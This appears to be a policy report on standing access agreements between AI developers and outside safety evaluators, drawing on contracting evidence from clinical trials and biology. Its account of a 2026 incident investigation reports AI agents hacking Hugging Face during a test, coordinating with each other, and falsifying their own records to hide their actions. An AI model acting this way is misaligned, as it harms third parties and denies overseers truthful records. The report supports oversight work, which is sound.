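The agreement also needs a default for disputed redactions. The evaluator could remove the passage for now, note the removal in the report, and send the dispute to a neutral reviewer whom both sides named when they signed. If the reviewer finds that the passage falls outside the agreed grounds for redaction, the evaluator can restore it. This gets the report out on time and protects a real secret in the meantime, though readers go without the passage for a few weeks.

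### Renewal

A term of twelve months seems about right for AI, with talks on the next version starting in month nine. If the two sides haven't finished by the renewal date, current jobs should continue and new ones should use the old terms for up to 90 days. Otherwise a developer could end the evaluator's access by negotiating slowly. Technical details such as approved devices and log formats belong in schedules that engineers can update every quarter without reopening the contract.

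Yearly renewal lets the developer drop an evaluator whose last report it disliked. The framework can't remove that risk, but it can require the developer to give written reasons for non-renewal and let the evaluator publish them.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Drug trials provide the best measurements of whether early agreement saves time. A company that sponsors a trial may need contracts with dozens of hospitals, each with its own lawyers. Some sponsors sign a master agreement with a hospital and then start each trial with a short letter. The Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement (ACTA) is instead a template that any sponsor and hospital can use.

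*Quantitative assessment of the impact of standard agreement templates* (Lawrence, Bruce and colleagues, 2023) describes how legal and contracting experts from 25 institutions wrote the Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement (ACTA) with input from drug companies. The experts listed 28 terms, ranked them by difficulty, and often started from compromises reached in earlier negotiations. The hardest terms included confidentiality, publication, liability, indemnities, insurance, and ownership of data and inventions. Lawyers negotiating AI agreements argue about nearly the same terms. The ACTA experts, who were volunteers, spent two years reaching consensus, according to *A collaborative, academic approach to optimizing the national clinical research infrastructure*, and published the template in October 2014.

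Two earlier studies collected data on master agreements. *Observational study of contracts processing at 29 CTSA sites* (Kiriakis, Gaich and colleagues, 2013) used shared definitions of when a negotiation ended to track contracts at 29 American research institutions. *Collaboration in Action* (Tran, Bowman-Carpio and colleagues, 2017) examined 581 new contracts at five University of California campuses.

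| Study | What it compared | Effect on time to settle terms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiriakis and colleagues | Contracts with and without a master agreement | 33 days shorter on average | Sites and sponsors weren't assigned at random |
| Tran and colleagues | The same, in 2013–2014 | 39 days instead of 73 | Sponsors with master agreements were more frequent partners |
| Lawrence and colleagues, first survey | About 90 uses of the ACTA at 55 organisations, 2015–2017 | 40 days saved on average | Self-reported estimates, ranging from a week to six months |
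| Lawrence and colleagues, second survey | 122 uses at 7 sites, 2019–2021 | 55 days saved on average | The sites had helped write the ACTA, and 6 of the 13 contacted gave no complete data |

All four results suggest a saving of one to two months, which is fairly strong support for the idea. Some of the saving probably has other causes. In the California data, sponsors with master agreements averaged six contracts each and others averaged two, so the lawyers may have known each other better. Some hospitals also moved contracts that used standard agreements to the front of the queue, which would speed up any contract.

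Agreeing on terms in advance did not reliably speed up contract signing. Kiriakis and colleagues found that master agreements had no significant effect on the time to full execution, which averaged 103 days. UIDP, a university and industry group that worked on the Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement (ACTA), describes the same study as showing a fall from 103 days to 73, but a difference of that size could have been due to chance. Reusing terms from an earlier negotiation did shorten the time to full execution, by 22 days.

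Tran and colleagues found a likely reason. In 86% of the new contracts, the lawyers had agreed the terms by the day the last of the other steps, such as ethics approval or the budget, was finished, so a faster negotiation would have made little difference to those trials. An AI developer could face similar delays, even with an excellent framework in place, if it waits until the first work order to vet staff or build a secure workspace.

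More than 350 organisations have agreed to accept the ACTA without changes, but registering doesn't oblige them to use it, and many hospitals kept renegotiating. The Mayo Clinic used modified versions 36 times between 2019 and 2021, averaging 28 days, and the University of Utah used them 30 times, averaging 58 days. Users most often changed the section on inventions. *The child and adolescent psychiatry trials network (CAPTN)* describes a seven-page master agreement with a two-page addendum for each study. Most investigators accepted it as written, but some universities negotiated at length. State universities in Arizona needed special wording because state law made their records public. An AI evaluator based at a public university could have the same problem.

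Issues specific to one trial can use up the time a template saves. Lawrence and colleagues report on six trials that used a related template for federally funded research. The median negotiation took 41 to 46 days in three of them, and 64, 109 and 151 days in the others. The trial with the 109-day median had a dispute over which version of a drug the sponsor would provide, and the slowest needed an attachment on European privacy law. The closest AI equivalents are a dispute over which checkpoint to test and a set of logs containing Europeans' personal data.

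Four COVID-19 trials used standard agreements, which took an average of 16 to 75 days to be fully signed, depending on the trial, compared with an earlier average of 103. But hospitals had put other studies on hold to prioritise these trials, so the standard agreements explain only part of the reduction.

The comparison with AI is weakest on motive. A drug company normally can't sell a new drug without trials, so it wants the hospital to sign. In the United States, an AI developer can usually launch a model without any outside test, and the test might embarrass it. Trials designed by university researchers are a closer match, because an outsider chooses the question. In California, these took 70 days to negotiate, compared with 59 for company-designed trials. Only 30 of the trials were researcher-designed, so the difference could be due to chance, but Tran and colleagues attribute the extra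 work partly to disputes over publication, inventions and liability.

Lawrence and colleagues say that negotiating a master agreement can take many months, or even years. If it saved 34 days per contract, as in California, a six-month negotiation would take six contracts to make up the time. An evaluator might take two years to do that many jobs for one developer. But this calculation understates the value of standing agreements, because a month of negotiation with no test pending does far less harm than a month lost just before a launch.

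### Evidence from biological materials

University laboratories often send each other cells, mice and pieces of DNA, usually under a material transfer agreement. In 1995, the US National Institutes of Health issued a standard form for public and nonprofit organisations, the *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (UBMTA).

*Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements* (Bubela, Guebert and Mishra, 2015) reports that the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA) had 532 signatories by 2015. Signing the master text didn't mean that institutions used it. The *MTA Survey* by AUTM, an association of university technology managers, found that only a minority of respondents used the NIH's standard agreements for transfers between universities in 2008. Only about a fifth of the 387 members invited responded, so the true share is uncertain. Bubela and colleagues criticise the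 University of California for using a modified UBMTA, because every change makes the recipient's lawyers review the document again.

Repositories that refuse to negotiate have done better. Addgene, a nonprofit that distributes plasmids (small loops of DNA), supplies material only to recipients who sign its agreement online without edits. DNASU, another repository, has more than 260 member institutions that agreed terms and signed in advance, so it can ship as soon as one of their scientists places an order. *DNASU plasmid and PSI:Biology-Materials repositories* reports that over 60% of orders benefit.

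Harvard's Office of Technology Development says it can often sign standard academic templates within a few days, while most transfer agreements take a few weeks and some with companies take months. The transfers that use the templates may be the easiest ones, so this comparison is not a controlled measurement of the time templates save.

Simple paperwork did not make scientists share everything. Bubela and colleagues cite estimates that researchers make only about 35% of mouse strains available to others, partly because they fear that rivals will publish first. A developer that fears its competitors could likewise sign a framework agreement and then find reasons to refuse each work order.

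The comparison with AI fails mainly because the stakes differ. Bubela and colleagues searched American, British and European legal databases and found 24 court cases involving these agreements, most of which didn't concern a breach. They conclude that most materials are worth too little to justify a complex contract, and that universities should reserve their lawyers' time for transfers with high commercial value or risk. An unreleased AI model clearly meets that standard. A published monitoring tool or a set of test questions is much more like a plasmid, so developers could accept outside safety tools under a short form with no edits, even if they negotiate access to their own models in detail.

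### Pandemic influenza contracts

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses advance contracts to prepare for flu pandemics. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu, objecting that companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. After long negotiations, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Companies that receive virus samples through WHO's laboratory network sign a contract promising something in return. A vaccine manufacturer chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price.

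The framework sets out a standard list of possible commitments, and each company chooses and negotiates its own. WHO signed the contracts one at a time over several years, which would have been far too slow during an outbreak. This is the main argument for having signed them beforehand.

There is no good measurement of how much time the contracts save. A coronavirus caused the 2020 pandemic, but the contracts covered only influenza. This is a reason for AI lawyers to avoid naming specific hazards in the framework. A framework written in 2024 to cover biological weapons and hacking might have left out models that deceive their overseers. The framework should cover any serious risk from the developer's models, and each work order should name the specific hazard.

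Vaccine doses are much easier to promise than access. WHO can count 10% of a production run, but access to an AI company can't be measured as a percentage, and a developer can technically grant it while withholding the most important document. WHO also has something that manufacturers need, while an evaluator has less to offer in return, mainly a credible report and perhaps help in meeting a legal duty. A developer may therefore have little to lose by delaying, so an advance contract may need the backing of a law or public pressure.

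### Objections to signing early

The most serious objection is that weak early terms become fixed. An evaluator that had signed a five-year agreement using OpenAI's 2025 wording would still need written approval to publish anything, while Transluce and Apollo Research now have better terms. Standard forms in other fields have also fixed weak terms in place. *Benefit sharing in genomic and biobanking research in Uganda* reports criticism that South Africa's standard agreement for sending out human samples gave local institutions and research participants too little protection.

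A one-year term limits the damage from poor terms. The evaluator can also ask for a clause entitling it to any better publication terms the developer later gives someone else. That clause could backfire, because a developer may refuse one evaluator a concession if it would have to extend it to four. A right to leave on 30 days' notice is simpler and probably more useful. An evaluator with no bargaining power outside a crisis may still want to consider waiting, since OpenAI's offers improved after the Hugging Face break-in.

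Standing agreements could also favour a few established assessors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of the most capable models. If a developer has vetted staff at three of them, it will naturally turn to those three, and a newcomer with a better test may never get the experience it needs to qualify.

Developers can reduce incumbents' advantage by publishing the blank framework and letting any evaluator that meets stated security standards sign it. AUTM's *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* describes a system like this, where new institutions join by signing the same master text. In Canada, a research consortium has opened a common agreement on sharing data and samples to any research organisation. The agreement had more than 30 signatories and the consortium hoped for over 250, according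 to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *New pan-Canadian data and sample transfer agreement a game-changer for clinical research*. Open joining wouldn't pay for a newcomer's security checks, so a developer could also reserve a few low-risk work orders each year for evaluators it hasn't used before, though incumbents would keep some advantage.

Standard terms can also become outdated. Kahl, Molloy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Opening options for material transfer* that biologists were still relying on the UBMTA, a form that predated widespread use of the web and gene synthesis. Addgene had built its electronic system around this form, which bars commercial use, so biotechnology companies couldn't directly get most of Addgene's plasmids, even though many had no special commercial value. Standardising had saved Addgene a great deal of effort, but it also made the outdated restriction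 hard to remove.

AI terms will go out of date much faster than clinical trial terms. A 2024 agreement that defined access as an API to a finished model would have been little use for an embedded assessment in 2026. Regular revision helps, and updates to the ACTA have covered remote monitoring and cloud storage of patients' data. The renewal date prompts a useful review only if the evaluator keeps a list of every clause that caused trouble during the year.

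Some lawyers doubt that one template can suit everyone. *This is a platform alteration*, written by people who run adaptive drug trials, says it is appropriate that many trials have no single template, because each added treatment may have particular needs. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says its members differ in their objectives and approaches. A library of standard clauses may therefore be more realistic than one contract for the whole industry. The National Cancer Institute describes such a library, which companies and cancer centres wrote together for clinical trials. Each AI developer could assemble its own framework from common clauses, and an evaluator's lawyer would need to read closely only the parts that differ.

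Finally, a template can hide the conflict between a developer who wants to keep a damaging finding private and an evaluator who wants to publish it. A phrase such as "reasonable redactions" lets both sign without deciding what happens in that case, so they may not discover their disagreement until a week before a report is due. To avoid this, the two sides could work through a hypothetical finding before signing, such as that the company's main monitor had been off for a month. They would decide who is told, what the developer may redact, and when the public learns of it. If their lawyers give different answers, the clause needs to be more specific.

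The evaluator can also have a conflict of interest. If it gets most of its work from one developer, it has a reason to keep that developer happy, and a standing agreement makes this worse because there is always future work to lose. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff, disclosing conflicts, and having colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings. Each work order could also require everyone involved to declare their financial interests and job applications again. None of this helps much if the evaluator can't afford to lose the developer, so before signing it should work out whether it could survive without the contract.

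## Putting the agreement to use in a crisis

The closest real case to an emergency access agreement is METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the models' hacking skills, and three outside researchers went on site to find out what the models had done and why. The researchers got access quickly and produced a useful report, but two weeks after they started, they had records of only about 30% of the relevant activity.

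### The investigation at OpenAI

The last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, and the public learned on 21 July that OpenAI's models were responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July and that work on OpenAI's premises began at 6:30 that evening. First access therefore came eight days after public disclosure, whereas OpenAI later took 65 days to announce its autumn assessors.

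Several things probably helped. The job was small: two METR staff and one Redwood researcher planned to stay for two days. The Redwood researcher worked as a METR contractor, which may have let one agreement cover all three people. OpenAI had just admitted to a serious incident, so it had a strong reason to bring in outsiders. METR had already published a list of questions for this kind of investigation, and six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resemble ones on that list, so the two sides had less to write from scratch.

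There is no clear public evidence that an earlier agreement helped. METR had tested OpenAI's models for years, so confidentiality terms or staff approvals may already have been in place, but this is a guess. Charnock and colleagues argue that arranging access in advance can speed up the response to an incident, partly because the evaluators will already know the developer's systems. This case supports the benefit of familiarity more clearly than the benefit of having paperwork in place. After gaining access, the investigators needed another 17 days to obtain a nearly complete set of records.

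The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose. The seven questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The investigators used about $400,000 of free model credits.

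### Why two days became six

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and part of the message board that the agents had used to coordinate. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and the full message board, but the board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, sent on 1 August, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had selected the records or what was missing.

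On 3 August METR proposed that OpenAI provide broader data, but offered to continue with the existing records and describe their limits if that was faster. OpenAI chose the faster option and invited the team back for 5 and 6 August. During that visit the investigators tried to trace a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could find the author of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

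OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts using a simple search that the investigators could check, and invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August. The final set, which overlapped with the old one, captured a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. The team learned only during this visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. If the agreement had held everyone to the original two days, the public report would not have included this finding.

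The on-site work took six days, but the report came out on 26 August, 28 days after the agreement. For about ten of those days, the investigators were waiting for OpenAI's comments on a draft. OpenAI spent part of that time checking their analysis and gathering data, so lawyers didn't cause the whole wait. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report.

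### What the investigators could not see or publish

The investigators couldn't query the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted research access (OpenAI, 2026), and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to ask for each dataset. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

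Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up the other 5% or so of the attackers. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out, and it found many ordinary mistakes. At first, automated safeguards triggered by the hacking material the team needed to read also hindered the work. OpenAI removed these safeguards for the investigation and raised the limit on how much text the model could process each minute from 40 million tokens (pieces of words) to 400 million.

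OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could say whether they thought any missing information was important. They judged that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

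METR disclosed that it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. An investigator that depends on an invitation will always have this problem, and a standing agreement reduces it only if the developer can't easily withdraw the invitation next time.

### How much time early work saves

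Suppose an evaluator needs legal terms, vetted staff and a working system before it can start. Legal review and vetting can run in parallel, and setup begins when both have finished. If legal review takes L days, vetting takes V days and setup takes S days, the evaluator waits max(L, V) + S days for access.

As an illustration, if legal review takes 40 days and staff vetting takes 30, and the two run at the same time before 10 days of setup, the evaluator gets access after 50 days. Settling the legal terms early cuts this only to 40 days, because the evaluator still has to wait for vetting. Vetting the staff early as well cuts it to 10. Vetting them early without settling the terms would save no time, because legal review would still take 40 days.

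| Days for legal review / vetting / setup | Nothing done early | Terms settled early | Terms settled and staff vetted early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 40 / 30 / 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Slower legal review: 90 / 30 / 10 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Faster legal review: 20 / 30 / 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Slower vetting: 40 / 60 / 10 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Slower setup: 40 / 30 / 20 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Everyone hurries: 6 / 4 / 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

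Suppose the emergency lasts 14 days, so the evaluator's findings must arrive within 14 days of the request to affect a decision, such as whether to keep running a model. In the first five rows, settling the terms early is never enough by itself. Completing the vetting early as well brings access within the 14 days, except where setup takes 20 days. Even in the starting case, access on day 10 leaves only four days for the work, and the team at OpenAI needed six days on site.

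The last row totals the eight days that OpenAI and METR took in July, though the split between the three steps is invented. When both sides move this quickly, the evaluator arrives in time even without a standing agreement. Doing the work early still increases the time left for the investigation from six days to twelve.

Someone also still has to approve a work order under a standing agreement. If approval takes five business days (a calendar week) and setup starts only afterwards, the ten days in the starting case become 17 and the evaluator arrives too late. An emergency work order should therefore let the engineers begin setup as soon as the evaluator asks. Keeping a secure workspace ready could save even more time. If it cut setup from ten days to two, the evaluator would have 12 days to work, provided someone signed the work order within those two days.

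Some emergencies are too short for any of this. The agents gained deep access to Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and had lost it by 13 July. Only an evaluator already inside OpenAI with access to live monitoring could have helped during the attack. This is one reason to prefer the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. In a fast takeoff, more than a month of ordinary progress could happen during even ten days of setup.

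### Failures that better drafting can mostly prevent

An immediate right to suspend access can stop a 14-day investigation, whereas a right to end the agreement on 30 days' notice can't, as long as access continues during the notice period. Developers need to be able to suspend access immediately, for instance if someone steals an evaluator's login, but the contract can list the permitted grounds and end any suspension after 48 hours unless a named executive renews it in writing. It should also require the developer to preserve all relevant records during the suspension.

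The security team may have good reasons to lock down a model just when investigators most want to test it. A contract could provide for a sealed copy that investigators can query under supervision. But a developer shouldn't have to restart a model that has just attacked another company, so the clause should let the security team refuse and give its reasons.

Disputes over scope, like the one EconoTimes reported between Apollo Research and OpenAI, are more likely than outright termination. In a crisis, the developer will know more than the evaluator about what happened, so it can easily limit the review to the part it already understands. A better default scope would cover the incident, its causes and its consequences, and the developer would have to justify each exclusion. The evaluator should be free to publish the exclusions, as METR did in August.

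Someone also has to settle such disputes quickly. The three-level process that Transluce and OpenAI agreed on may work well in a six-week pilot. But if each level took three working days, an answer would take at least 11 calendar days, leaving at most three days of a 14-day emergency. In the emergency version, disputes should go straight to one person who must decide within a day.

A change of leadership doesn't cancel a contract, but it can remove the people who made it work. If the agreement names one executive to sign work orders, it may fail when that executive leaves. It should instead name a post and a deputy, and specify what happens if both posts are empty. The same applies to everyday contacts, since one of the researchers OpenAI fired in October had been a contact for an evaluator investigating this incident. A new chief executive who dislikes outside testing is harder to deal with,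 because a hostile company can follow every term of a contract and still be very slow.

The evaluator may also have too few approved people free to send. Suppose a job needs three people, and each approved person has a 40% chance of being free at short notice. With exactly three people approved, all three will be free only about 6% of the time. With eight approved, at least three will be free about 68% of the time. These figures are illustrative and probably too optimistic for a real crisis, because an incident at one developer may prompt urgent checks at the others.

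A retainer can pay for a few people to stay on call, if the evaluator accepts money from developers. Agreements with several organisations would also help, because the developer would have more than one to call. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for every leading developer to embed multiple evaluators and let them examine significant incidents. Its main reason for including multiple evaluators is to bring in different views and expertise.

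The contract should reserve computing power as well as people. It could also approve a second AI model for the analysis, so that investigators don't have to rely on a model that took part in the incident. A developer would probably refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor's service, but a downloadable model could run on the developer's own machines.

### Failures that need law or outside enforcement

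A developer that refuses the work order is much harder to deal with. The contract can oblige it to accept one after a serious incident, but the evaluator then has to enforce that promise in time. A court can issue an emergency order within days, though it may hesitate to make a company open its most sensitive systems to outsiders. Private arbitration can be too slow. The International Chamber of Commerce gives its emergency arbitrators 15 days from receiving the file, which is too late in a 14-day emergency, though the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce gives them five. Damages paid a year later wouldn't help much, since the evaluator wanted access and the harm from a missed finding may fall on other people.

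Publicity is the quickest substitute. If the evaluator can announce a refusal within a day, without the developer's approval, customers, journalists and regulators can ask why. This works best on a company that already has public attention and wants to look responsible, which was OpenAI's position in July. It would do little against a company that has kept the incident secret, because the evaluator may never learn about it.

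Charnock and colleagues cite laws that provide for on-site inspections in nuclear power, banking and meat production, so inspectors in those industries don't rely on a company's permission. American nuclear regulations give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, and AI evaluators are trying to negotiate similar access one company at a time. A similar AI law could require a developer to report a serious incident, preserve the evidence, and admit a qualified investigator within a fixed number of hours. The investigator would still need secrecy rules and somewhere to work, so much of a standing agreement would remain useful.

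Existing AI laws don't quite do this. Illinois' SB 315 includes an annual independent audit of whether a large developer complies with its requirements, according to Charnock and colleagues. That audit might happen months before or after an incident. The European Commission has yet to show how quickly it could use its power to demand access. Charnock and colleagues also propose taking particularly serious concerns to a government body when a company's own oversight has failed to deal with them, but that would help only if the body could act on them.

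No contract can override a government order either. The American export controls on two Anthropic models in June lasted 18 days, so a similar order could outlast the emergency. The parties can agree that an order pauses the work without ending it. Only the government can create an exemption for safety investigators, and it would be better to ask for one before an incident.

### A rehearsal

A rehearsal can show whether the people, accounts and deadlines in an agreement work. The invented rehearsal below uses Heron, the fictional model from the earlier work order.

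In the rehearsal, the developer discovers that agents running Heron have sent internal files to an outside account, and it must decide within 14 days whether to keep using the model for its own research. Engineers write fake logs beforehand, containing a few facts for the evaluators to find, and put them in the real secure workspace. One organiser on each side knows the date, and everyone else knows only the quarter.

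The organisers add some problems. The head of safety testing, who normally signs work orders, is on leave. One approved evaluator has changed jobs. The first batch of logs covers only 30% of the relevant activity, as happened at OpenAI, and nobody tells the evaluators. They should notice the gap and ask for the rest. They then write a two-page report that includes an embarrassing finding, for example that a manager ignored an earlier warning, and the developer's lawyers decide what to redact.

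Both sides record the times in hours. The targets below are only suggestions.

| Step | Target | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| First call to a reply from someone who can act | 2 hours | The listed contact has left |
| Reply to a signed work order | 24 hours | A lawyer reopens the main agreement |
| Signature to three approved evaluators on site | 24 hours | A replacement needs a new security check |
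| Arrival to first successful login | 4 hours | The account opens an empty folder or the wrong model |
| Login to records that bear on the question | 24 hours | Nobody can explain how the developer chose them |
| Request for more records to an answer | 24 hours | Nobody knows who may approve it |
| Draft report to redaction decisions | 72 hours | The lawyers remove the embarrassing finding without giving a permitted reason |

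If the first five steps all meet their targets, the evaluators have useful records after 78 hours, or just over three days. That leaves more than ten days of the emergency for the investigation, the report and any disputes.

Fast rehearsal times can be misleading if people achieved them by breaking the rules. An engineer might lend an evaluator a login, or a researcher might send a file without approval. Neither is likely to happen in a real incident, when everyone is nervous and security staff are watching, so the organisers should count any step completed this way as failed. They should repeat failed steps within a month rather than wait for the next full rehearsal.

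A rehearsal would take several people away from their work for a few days, and two a year are probably enough. It mostly tests whether a developer can give access quickly. A smooth rehearsal is only weak evidence that the developer will be willing to give access after a real finding, because a company has little to lose by being open about invented misconduct.

### A short readiness test

Someone who has to judge an agreement can ask both sides these questions, and ask for proof of each answer:

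1. Can someone on duty today sign an emergency work order without sending it to the legal department?
2. Have at least twice as many evaluators as the job needs passed their checks, and have they confirmed this quarter that they could drop other work?
3. Has an evaluator's account reached real records in the past month?
4. If the developer gave notice today, would access continue for longer than the emergency?
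5. Must a named person settle a dispute over scope within a day?
6. Can the evaluator publish a refusal, a suspension or a missing dataset without the developer's approval?
7. In the last rehearsal, did the evaluators have useful records with at least half of the emergency still left?

A "no" to any of the first three means the evaluator probably won't start on time. A "no" to the fourth, fifth or sixth means the developer could stop or quietly limit the work once it has started. If the two sides have never held a rehearsal, the answer to the last question is "no".
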